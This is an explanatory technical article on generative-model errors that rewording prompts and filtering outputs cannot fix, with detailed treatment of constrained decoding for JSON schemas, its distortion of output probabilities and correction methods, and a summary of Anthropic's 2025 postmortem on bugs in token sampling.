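# Errors of generative models that better prompts and output filters do not fix

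## How text and image generators work, and where an error can be corrected

Generative models are programs that produce new text, images or other media after training on very large collections of examples. Language models write text and code, and diffusion models draw pictures from a written description. Some of their errors are factual violations, in which the output states or shows something false about the world or about a document the user supplied. Others are structural violations, which break a rule of form, as when a data file lacks its closing bracket or a hand has six fingers.

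When a generative model makes an error, people usually reword the request, known as the prompt, or check the output and discard it if it fails. Both remedies take little effort and require no access to the inside of the model. Some errors remain despite these remedies because of how the model turns a prompt into an output.

### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text so far passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses weights, which are numbers set during training, to turn lists of numbers called activations into new lists. In the attention layers, every position in the text draws on other positions in varying proportions. After the last layer, the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

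The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. A decoding procedure then picks one token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the least probable token in this example would still be chosen about once in 28 draws. Many systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. In this example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the most probable token's probability to 88 percent.

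The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text until it produces a special stop token or reaches a length limit. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore write the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. An early wrong token affects the probabilities of all later ones, and the ordinary loop has no step that deletes it or checks a statement against the world. In *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) describe language models as probability-calculating machines with no built-in way to verify what they produce. Products can add search tools and checks around the loop without changing the loop itself.

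### How a diffusion model draws

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing random noise in many small steps. Developers first take captioned pictures, mix a known amount of noise into each, and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts with an image of pure noise and uses the network to estimate which part of it is noise. It subtracts some of the estimate and repeats this on the result, often for a few dozen steps. A rule called the sampler sets the size of each step. Many systems do all this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it into pixels at the end.

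The text condition acts at every step. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the network combines with the half-cleaned canvas, commonly through attention. Many systems also amplify the effect of the prompt. They estimate the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

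A value of w above 1 ties the picture more closely to the prompt, usually at some cost in variety.

A diffusion model revises the whole image at every step, rather than fixing one patch at a time as a language model fixes each token. The early steps still settle most of the layout, and the late ones mainly fill in texture, so an object missing halfway through rarely appears by the end. No step includes a count of the objects or fingers. Some other image generators produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, so what holds for language models largely holds for them too.

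### Five places to act

An attempt to correct an error can act on the prompt, the generation step, the internal activations, the weights or the finished output.

| Place | What changes | Example in text | Example in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The input | Clearer instructions, worked examples | A fuller description |
| Generation step | The rule that yields the next token or the next canvas | Blocking tokens that would break a format | Adjusting the canvas between denoising steps |
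| Internal activations | The numbers inside the network during one run | Adding a vector to one layer | Strengthening the link between a word and a region |
| Weights | The model itself | Training on new examples | Training on new captioned pictures |
| Finished output | Only which outputs reach the user | Running tests on generated code | Counting objects with a detector |

Ji and colleagues' 2023 primer describes four popular ways to control language models: editing the training data, fine-tuning on chosen examples, training on feedback from people or another model, and screening prompts and outputs. None of these acts while the model is generating its output, but later research has developed methods that do. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on reducing fluent but false statements without retraining. It classifies 23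 as acting on token scores, 48 on internal states, and 11 on the input evidence, though the review's emphasis on internal states inflates the count for that group.

Several common techniques are harder to classify. Retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and pastes passages in front of the question, changes the prompt. It can supply a fact that the weights lack, but the model still generates its output in the same way. Drawing several outputs and keeping the best is filtering, however elaborate the ranking, because the model generates each candidate as usual. Sending a finished draft back to the model for revision combines a check on the output with a new prompt.

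A checker that acts on a half-finished output is a generation-time intervention, because its verdict changes what the model produces next. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a generator writes zeros and ones with equal probability and the task accepts only a string of D zeros. A filter on complete strings uses D model calls per attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^D, so the filter needs D·2^D calls on average. A checker that rejects each wrong token immediately needs an average of two calls per position, or 2D in all. For a string of 20 zeros, the filter needs about 21 million calls on average and the checker needs 40.

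The example assumes a checker that determines without error whether a partial string can still be completed correctly. Trained checkers only approximate this. Rejecting tokens one by one can also distort the relative probabilities of valid outputs. Botta and colleagues prove this with a task that requires at least one zero in the string. The string of ones with a single zero at the end comes out twice as often as any other valid string.

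In the narrow sense, "intervening in generation" means changing the generation step or the activations during a run without changing the weights. The wide sense also includes retraining, because new weights produce new scores at every step. An operator can apply a narrow intervention to one request and drop it for the next, whereas retraining affects every later output, including those the old weights would have got right. A narrow intervention may still need data. Some of the methods in Huang's review use the model as it is, others calibrate a setting on examples, and others train a small auxiliary program, all without changing the model's weights.

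### What a prompt can reach

Theoretical results on prompting seem to contradict one another until one looks at which weights each of them assumes. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, take the weights as given. They analyse a prefix, meaning anything placed in front of the user's input, inside a single attention layer. Without the prefix, position i gives position j a share of attention A_ij. A prefix one position long takes a share α for itself, and each remaining share becomes (1 − α)A_ij. All of them shrink by the same factor, so their ratios stay as they were. If the word "tomato" attended mostly to "salad" before, it still does. The output of the layer at that position changes from t to

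(1 − α)t + αv,

where v is a vector that depends on the prefix alone. The prefix can push the output towards v, more or less strongly, but it cannot make the layer compare the words of the input in a new way. New weights can.

Petrov and colleagues tested this consequence on a one-layer model trained to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91 percent of the time. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85 percent accuracy. Training only a prefix, which is more flexible than any typed prompt, gave 0 percent. A second model had learned four tasks equally, without any indication of which one a user wanted. A prefix raised its accuracy on the chosen task from about 25 percent to between 90 and 98 percent. With a prefix, a larger model could also combine skills in a new way, sorting and then adding one, with 93 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was only 1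 percent on a counting task that required a skill it had never learned.

These are toy models, and the restriction on attention holds strictly only within one layer. A prefix's effect on one layer can change attention in the next, so a prefix can do more in a deep network than the single-layer formula suggests. The experiments support the more modest conclusion that prompts select and combine skills that training has already put into the weights.

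Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) derive a similar limit from probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. For such a network, a prompt serves as evidence about the coin's bias, and a suitable prompt can prepare it for a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time. No prompt could prepare it optimally for a coin equally likely to be a 20 percent or an 80 percent coin, because evidence strong enough to rule out all the other biases also rules out one of these two. Changing the network's weights removed this limit.

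Some research on prompting examines whether a model could have weights that let a prompt steer it to any output. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, construct a single attention head that can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, to any accuracy, if the prefix is long enough. Each position of the prefix stores the desired output at one point, and attention interpolates between the points. The paper's bound on the prefix length is enormous. For an allowed error ε on a sphere of dimension m, it grows as (1/ε)^(10+14m+4m²), and at m = 8, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, the exponent is 378. A tighter bound may exist. For functions of whole sequences, the construction also needs weights that Petrov, Torr and Bibi consider highly unlikely to arise from training on real data.

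*Ask, and it shall be given* proves a similar result, that some fixed transformer (the standard architecture of language models) can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that even an attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of functions. However, the proof uses a soft prompt, a sequence of numerical vectors that nobody can type, so the result does not apply to a user rewording a request.

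Yu and colleagues prove several limits on ordinary text prompts. For some sets of questions, every transformer has some set of answers that no prompts of manageable length can produce. A prompt much shorter than the answer loses influence over the later parts of that answer. When the prompt is very much longer than the answer, the question loses its influence, and different questions of the same length that end in the same token receive the same answer. These theorems describe what happens as lengths grow, and do not predict whether rewording a prompt will fix a particular error. Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Experimenters can therefore report only the best prompt found so far, and one failed prompt is weaker evidence that prompting cannot fix an error than a failed search over many prompts.

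### What a filter can reach

Filtering obeys simple arithmetic. Let p be the fraction of outputs that are good, s the rate at which the filter accepts good outputs, and f the rate at which it accepts bad ones. A share ps of all drafts is good and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is bad and passes. The good share of what the filter releases is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that 5 percent of drafts are good and that the filter is right 95 percent of the time on good and bad drafts alike, so p = 0.05, s = 0.95 and f = 0.05. Good drafts that pass make up 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 percent of all drafts, and bad drafts that pass make up 0.95 × 0.05, which is the same share. The filter therefore raises the share of good outputs from 5 to 50 percent, which may be well worth having, but half of what it releases is still bad. Since 9.5 percent of drafts pass, the system must generate about 10.5 drafts on average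 for each one it releases. If p were 0.5, 95 percent of the outputs the same filter released would be good.

Generating more drafts does not raise the ceiling. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this point about code that passes incomplete tests, and reports that the best number of attempts was often below ten when false acceptances were penalized. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for a system that makes N drafts and releases one of the accepted ones at random. If q is the share of drafts that pass, the chance of releasing a good one is the ceiling above multiplied by 1 − (1 − q)^N. In the example, the chance is about 32 percent with 10 drafts and 49.7 percent with 50. If the system instead releases the draft with the highest score, the limit becomes the share of good drafts among those with top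 scores, which can be higher or lower than the ceiling above.

Raising the ceiling requires a filter with fewer false acceptances. For 95 percent of releases to be good at p = 0.05, with s still at 0.95, f would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.26 percent. Model-based checkers often have much higher rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such errors, cites a language model that judged mathematics answers with 33.6 percent false positives and 16.2 percent false negatives. If these rates are used as f and 1 − s, only about 12 percent of releases would be good at p = 0.05. The survey also cites a stricter checker that accepted 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. At the same p, about 62 percent of its releases would be good, and each release would take about 20 draws. Where an exact checker exists, such as a program that tests whether a file obeys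 a grammar, f is zero and only the number of draws matters.

The formula treats p as one number, but p differs from request to request. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved problems in a mathematics benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96 percent of them. The figure calculated from the measured solve rates is 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. On such requests a filter has almost no correct answers to select. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) adds that when an answer passes only after many failures, those failures suggest a low p, so the accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

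Adding checkers helps less than it might because their mistakes overlap. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. It did so on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

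When the probability p of a good output is zero, a filter can block every output, which may spare the user some harm, but it cannot release a good one. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that filters outside a model cannot always catch harmful prompts or outputs efficiently. Their result concerns deliberate misuse, not ordinary error.

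### A test in three parts

One failed prompt is not enough to show that an error needs a change to generation. The same three-part test applies to every error, from broken file formats to six-fingered hands. The first part tests the best known prompt, including retrieved documents if the model lacks a fact. The second tests the best known filter and records the number of outputs sampled and, if measured, the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. The third changes the generation step, the activations or the weights. The prompt stays fixed so that any improvement can be attributed to that change.

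The comparison must account for how much computation each method uses. A decoding method that runs the model twice for every token should be compared with a filter that can choose between two drafts. Huang applies the same standard to methods that go back and rewrite earlier tokens, since they get chances to repair an error that a single pass does not. For retraining, the one-off computation counts too, but it matters less as the new weights serve more requests.

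A model can make fewer false statements just by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, so accuracy on the answers it gives is not a sufficient measure. Huang therefore asks for separate figures on factual correctness, on faithfulness to a supplied source, and on how many questions receive an informative answer. Faithfulness and correctness can conflict within a single reply. For example, if a passage names the previous holder of an office, an intervention that makes the model follow the passage more closely will also make it name the wrong person as the current holder.

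## Text that breaks a required format

Software that uses a language model's output often needs it in a fixed format. One of the most common is JSON, in which braces enclose named fields, as in `{"value": 12}`. A JSON Schema specifies, for example, which fields the text must contain, whether a field holds a number or a string, and how long a string may be. If the model leaves out a closing brace, the receiving program cannot read the text. If the model writes a word where a number belongs, the program may stop or store a bad record.

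A program called a validator can detect these structural violations without error, so the only uncertainty in filtering is how many drafts the model must generate to get a valid one.

### How often prompting alone fails

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports three scores from the company's own test of how well models follow complex schemas. An older model, gpt-4-0613, scored less than 40 percent. A newer one, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to follow complicated schemas, scored 93 percent, and 100 percent with constrained decoding. Only the last two scores come from the same model, so the gap between the first two does not measure the effect of training on schemas.

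Newer models still break a required format when only the prompt specifies it, and their failure rates vary widely. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 with the schema in the prompt and no constrained decoding. Each question took three steps (listing entities, collecting facts and answering), each with its own schema. The share of attempts that failed ranged from 3.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 4.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 at 21.4 percent. Across all the models, 75.7 percent of first attempts were valid.

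About 60 percent of the failures began with a Markdown code fence, a row of three backticks that marks a block of code. A few lines of code can strip the fence, but only 48 percent of the fenced outputs were valid without it. Most of the invalid ones exceeded a length limit. In some failures, a model followed a rule only in part. One rule required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter, but a GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`.

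Verma also tested Haiku with a sterner format instruction and with a prompt that included worked examples. The failure rate was 64.9 percent with the original prompt, 52.4 percent with the sterner instruction and 50 percent with the examples. Verma did not match the questions across the three groups, so the differences may not be due to the wording.

Changing the prompt can fix some format errors. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, found that several models with fewer than 4 billion weights copied the schema back instead of filling it in. Their non-compliance rate was 2 to 3 percent for flat schemas and 68 to 69 percent for schemas with a separate section of reusable definitions. Writing out each definition where the schema uses it is an easy workaround.

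Prompting with examples is less reliable for large schemas. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected about 9,600 schemas from real software. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-weight model, produced valid output for 90 percent of a set of function-call schemas, but for only 13 percent of a set from GitHub with 100 to 500 fields each. Small error rates compound across fields. If a model got each field right 99 percent of the time, independently, a text with 100 fields would be valid 37 percent of the time and one with 500 fields 0.7 percent of the time.

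### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding acts when the model chooses a token. OpenAI's announcement illustrates it with a schema for an object with one field, `value`, which must hold a number.

1. Before generation starts, a program compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted string. Here the grammar requires an opening brace, the name `"value"`, a colon, a number and a closing brace, with optional spaces between them.
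2. A parser follows the output and records its position in the grammar. After `{"val`, the only permitted continuation is the rest of the name.
3. The program works out which tokens in the vocabulary can come next from that position. It sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a probability of zero. This is called masking.
4. The decoding procedure picks one of the remaining tokens in the usual way, greedily or by sampling. The parser moves forward, and the loop returns to step 3. The stop token becomes available only when the object is complete.

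In the earlier example of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, a grammar that ruled out the first token would leave the other two with probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. Their ratio does not change, because masking only divides both by a smaller total.

The procedure guarantees the format because after every step the text can still be extended into a valid string, and the model can stop only when the text is valid. This holds whatever the model's weights are, so a poor model with a correct mask produces well-formed output with poor contents.

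A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot match the brackets in nested data when there is no limit on how deep the nesting goes. A parser for a context-free grammar can, because it keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open. OpenAI chose context-free grammars for this reason.

The check must also be fast, since a vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens. OpenAI processes each new schema once, typically in under 10 seconds, and reuses the result. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a method that finds all valid tokens in one pass through the parser's stack and runs nearly as fast as unconstrained decoding. A constraint can even save time. Where the grammar leaves only one possible continuation, an open-source tool called Guidance inserts it without running the model for each token. In Geng and colleagues' tests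 on function-call schemas, Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the model alone.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only finished outputs. If generation reaches its length limit, the user receives only the valid beginning of an output. This can happen when a grammar allows strings of any length, because the grammar never forces the model to end a string. A refusal also breaks the schema. OpenAI's system lets the model decline an unsafe request and flags the reply so the receiving program can recognise the refusal.

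Translating a schema into a grammar can also fail, because most tools support only part of JSON Schema. Geng and colleagues counted the schemas for which each system produced a valid output, and the table shows these counts as percentages of all schemas in each set.

| Schemas | Model alone | Guidance | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 89 |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65 | 86 | 59 | 29 |
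| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38 | 69 | 29 | 12 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13 | 41 | 3 | 9 |

Outlines, another open-source tool, did worse than the unconstrained model on all three GitHub sets, mainly because it often exceeded the 40-second time limit. OpenAI's service ran a different model, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. It accepted only 9 percent of the largest schemas but produced valid output for every schema it accepted. The benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's repository, which is a reason for some caution about Guidance's lead.

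A tool may also accept a schema and enforce it too loosely. Geng and colleagues ran an official test suite covering 45 categories of schema features. XGrammar, a third open-source tool, failed to compile a schema in 3 categories but let invalid outputs through in 38. Outlines failed to compile a schema in 42 categories and let invalid outputs through in 8.

Rejected schemas were still a problem in 2026. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their providers' JSON Schema modes, with the strict setting off. GPT-5.6's outputs complied with the schema 98.8 percent of the time. Excluding rate-limited calls, Claude's service rejected 4.5 percent of calls with the simplest schemas and 91 percent of those with the most complex.

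JSON Schema cannot express some rules, so a mask compiled from a schema cannot enforce them. One such rule, which Verma's validator checked, is that the stated number of entities must match the length of the list.

### What masking does to the probabilities

Masking, like the token-by-token rejection that Botta and colleagues studied, changes how often each valid text comes out. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and the model goes on to a valid ending with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Without a constraint, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9 percent of its texts are valid and start with A, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent are valid and start with B. Among valid texts, the share that starts with A is 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9 percent.

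Masking permits both A and B at the first step because each can lead to a valid ending, so the model still picks A 90 percent of the time. At the next step, the mask removes the most likely endings and leaves only those to which the model gave a total probability of 1 percent.

To get the proportions right, the decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would finish with a valid text if it continued freely from that token. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this chance the expected future grammaticality. Masking replaces it with 1 if any valid ending exists and with 0 if none does. Masking causes no distortion when the chance is the same for every permitted token, but in the example it is 90 times higher for B than for A.

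Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. When they asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model complied about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 and every five-digit string beginning with 1. Under masking, only 30 percent of the outputs ended in 1, because a first digit of 0 forced four more zeros. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the same grammar for a model that gives every five-digit binary string the same probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a 1 in 17 chance of appearing, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

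### Correcting the distortion

Drawing whole texts and discarding the invalid ones gives the right proportions. However, the number of attempts has no upper limit (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025). In the example with A and B, it takes ten on average. Several methods aim for the same proportions with less waste.

Park and colleagues' method, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), uses earlier outputs to adjust the probabilities of later ones. It starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes along each path. If the first output in the example starts with A, ASAp finds that only 1 percent of the probability after A was valid. For the next draw, it weights A by 0.9 × 0.01 and B, which is still unexplored, by 0.1 × 1, so the chance of A falls to 8 percent. After an output that starts with B, the chance of A settles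 at the correct 9 percent.

The method provably converges, but it can need many samples. Park and colleagues took 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B. On one string-handling problem, the method produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, where convergence was slow, the method produced 69 and masking produced 363. Restoring the model's own distribution helps most when the model already gives correct answers a high probability.

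Sequential Monte Carlo develops several partial texts, called particles, in parallel. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) extend each particle by one token with masked decoding. They then multiply its weight by the total probability that the permitted tokens had before masking. A low total means that the model gave most of its probability to forbidden tokens, which often indicates a dead end. They then resample the particles in proportion to their weights, so that promising texts appear several times and poor ones drop out.

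In the example, a particle that starts with A gets a final weight of 0.01, and one that starts with B gets 0.9. With very many particles, an output drawn in proportion to these weights starts with A 9 percent of the time. Ten particles are too few to match this share, because there is a 35 percent chance that none of them starts with B. With ten particles, outputs start with A about 39 percent of the time overall, and with 50 particles, about 11 percent.

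Loula and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B turned questions into database queries, its accuracy was 53.1 percent without constraints, 55.9 percent with masking, and 59.7 percent with masking and weights. The full method also redraws the particles and runs checks that are too slow to apply to every token, such as whether a column belongs to the table in the query, and it reached 62 percent. In writing formal goals for a planning program, the full method raised accuracy from 8.6 percent under masking to 41.9 percent, while the weights alone made no significant difference. On that task, the extra checks and redrawing therefore improved accuracy more than correcting the distortion did.

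*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces the computation needed to check tokens. It draws one token from the model's distribution and tests only that token rather than the whole vocabulary. If the token is invalid, the method removes it and draws again. The accepted tokens follow the same distribution as under masking. A short second round of draws gives an unbiased estimate of the total probability of the valid tokens, which sequential Monte Carlo needs to compute its weights.

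The table shows results for JSON that had to match a schema and strings that had to match a complicated pattern. All runs used Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, and times are in seconds per request.

| Method | JSON valid | Time | Pattern matched | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 68.3% | 2.4 | 57.0% | 0.10 |
| Constraint on each token | 78.1% | 3.8 | 99.3% | 0.13 |
| Ten drafts, then a filter | 84.5% | 6.2 | 78.1% | 0.28 |
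| Corrected constraint, five particles | 90.3% | 10.5 | 99.0% | 0.36 |

The two tasks differed in how well a program could check unfinished text. The pattern checker accepted a partial text only if it could still be completed validly, so constraining each token solved nearly every case in little more time than one unconstrained draft. Testing the whole vocabulary gave similar accuracy but took 6.9 seconds. The JSON checker caught only some violations before the text was finished. On that task, the filter beat the uncorrected constraint, and the corrected constraint scored another six points higher but took about two-thirds more time.

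### Whether format rules harm reasoning

Researchers also disagree about how a required format affects the quality of the answers. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and two similar formats on five models. On reasoning tasks, the required formats usually reduced accuracy, and stricter format rules generally lowered it further. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87 percent on school mathematics problems when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 23 percent when it also specified the fields. On classification tasks, however, a JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

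In Tam and colleagues' own data, some of these losses appear to have other causes. About 60 percent of Haiku's JSON answers to the mathematics problems failed to parse, so broken formatting probably explains much of its loss. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not contribute to it. Parsing failures do not explain every loss, however. On the same task, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 38 points lower in JSON than in free text, though only 0.15 percent of its JSON answers failed to parse.

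A later test with gpt-4o-mini compared requesting a format with enforcing it. On the mathematics problems, the model scored 94.6 percent in free text, 87.2 percent when the prompt requested JSON and 91.7 percent when constrained decoding enforced a schema. The model also scored higher with enforcement than with a request on the two other reasoning tasks, but these differences were smaller than the variation between prompts. In this test, the mathematics score fell when the model had to use a format, and constrained decoding did not add to the loss.

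In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied to the study on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured generation, and attributed the losses to weak prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), an independent re-analysis, agrees that the study had major flaws but still reaches the conclusion in its title. Geng and colleagues repeated the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, placing a reasoning field before the answer field. With Guidance, accuracy on the three tasks rose from 50.7 to 54 percent, 52.6 to 55.9 percent and 80.1 to 83.8 percent. The other tools mostly brought smaller gains.

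In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical explanation for the mixed results. They prove that a grammar which permits only a final answer reduces the range of problems a model can solve, because it prevents the model from writing out intermediate steps. Adding grammar rules that allow these steps restores that range. Their method lets the model write freely and applies the grammar only between markers around the answer. On tests of symbolic reasoning, it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the constrained and unconstrained methods they compared it with.

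Developers can avoid the worst losses by placing the reasoning before the answer or outside the format. A well-ordered schema may still slightly lower scores on some tasks, since gpt-4o-mini lost a few points on mathematics.

### From syntax to types

Forcing a model's output to follow a programming language's grammar guarantees correct brackets and keywords, but the program may still fail to compile. The line `let n: number = "five"` follows the syntax of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, yet the compiler rejects it because it assigns text to a variable that must hold a number.

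*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) extends masking to type errors. Its parser tracks the type of every variable and expression as the model writes. If a statement needs a number and the model begins with the name of a text variable, the parser searches for operations that could turn the expression into a number, such as taking the length of the text. It allows the name only if it finds one.

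The method cut compilation errors by more than half and raised the share of programs that worked correctly. Syntax rules alone removed far fewer errors, since most failures were type errors. The method needs a much more complex parser, which engineers must build for each programming language.

### When validating and retrying is enough

Many developers validate the finished text instead of using constrained decoding. If the text fails, they call the model again with the validator's error message in the prompt. Verma's pipeline worked this way, with up to three retries per step, and completed 948 of 973 runs. Seven of the nine models completed every run. On one of the two question sets, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run, where the minimum was three. Haiku completed 142 of 166 runs and averaged 9.36 attempts per completed run.

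The error messages probably helped, because none of Haiku's 475 first attempts was valid but 240 of the second attempts were. All 24 steps that ran out of retries ended on a length violation. The first attempt at each step already contained the violation inside a code fence, but the validator reported only that it could not parse the text. Verma proposes stripping the fence before composing the error message, but did not test this.

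Retrying is good enough when most drafts are valid and a short delay does no harm. If 95 percent of drafts are valid and attempts are independent, four attempts all fail about six times in a million. With the 13 percent success rate of the small Llama model on the largest GitHub schemas, four attempts would produce a valid output 43 percent of the time if all the schemas were equally hard, and less often in reality because some are much harder than others. Retrying with the same prompt also requires random sampling, because greedy decoding would return the same text.

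Where both methods would work, retrying has the advantage over constrained decoding that it needs no access to the logits and can enforce rules that JSON Schema cannot express. If the retry prompt omits error messages, it also preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid texts. Constrained decoding is the better choice for small models, long outputs and services that handle so many requests that retries become expensive. An operator can also combine the two by using constrained decoding to enforce the schema and then validating the output against the remaining rules.

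### Valid JSON with false values

An output can satisfy every rule of a schema and still contain false values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract information from sources into JSON. GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema on 99.3 percent of records, but only 79.8 percent of its values were correct, and it got 46.9 percent of records entirely right. The highest share of correct values for any model was 83 percent on ordinary text, 67.2 percent on text from scanned documents and 23.7 percent on long meeting transcripts.

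Under the strict scoring, a model received no credit if it wrote "United States" where the answer key had "American", or if it listed the right items in the wrong order. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from wording or order. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and one of the models compared is their own company's.

Constrained decoding can cause factual errors. If a schema requires a date and the document contains none, the mask blocks every way of leaving the field empty, so the model has to invent a date. OpenAI's example schema for meeting notes avoids this by letting the due date be null, the JSON value for missing data. The mask then permits both null and a date, so the model can still choose the one that doesn't match the notes.

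## Errors in picking the next token: stray characters, loops and a missing emoji

On 17 September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which explains how three separate software faults had made some of its Claude models' answers worse since early August. One fault sent some requests to the wrong group of servers. The other two interfered with the choice of the next token, so users received words that the model would hardly ever have produced on working software.

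### Two faults in the software around the model

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. A change meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in that context. A reply to an English question could contain the Thai word for "hello", and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

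The other fault was in how Claude discards unlikely tokens before sampling. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens contains many bad choices at any point in a text. If their combined probability is 1 percent, an answer of 1,000 tokens will include about ten of them. Top-k sampling avoids this by keeping only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, which for Claude is typically 0.99 or 0.999. In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with a threshold of 0.9 would both discard the third.

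Both rules require the system to rank the tokens, which is awkward when the model is spread over tens of chips. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which the system should always pick that token. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. The numbers 0.400 and 0.401, for example, round to the same value in the 16-bit format but not in 32 bits. Different operations could therefore rank different tokens first, which sometimes caused the code to drop the most probable one.

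The engineers first added a workaround. In late August 2025 they deployed a rewrite that dealt with the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also kept a second bug from showing. To save time, Claude used an approximate top-k operation, which should make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

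Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably also affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. According to the company's status notice, which Willison (2025) quotes, the errors in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 occurred from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, added Opus 3 on 12 September. Anthropic reversed the change on all three models, although it could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4. It then switched to an exact top-k operation and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency.

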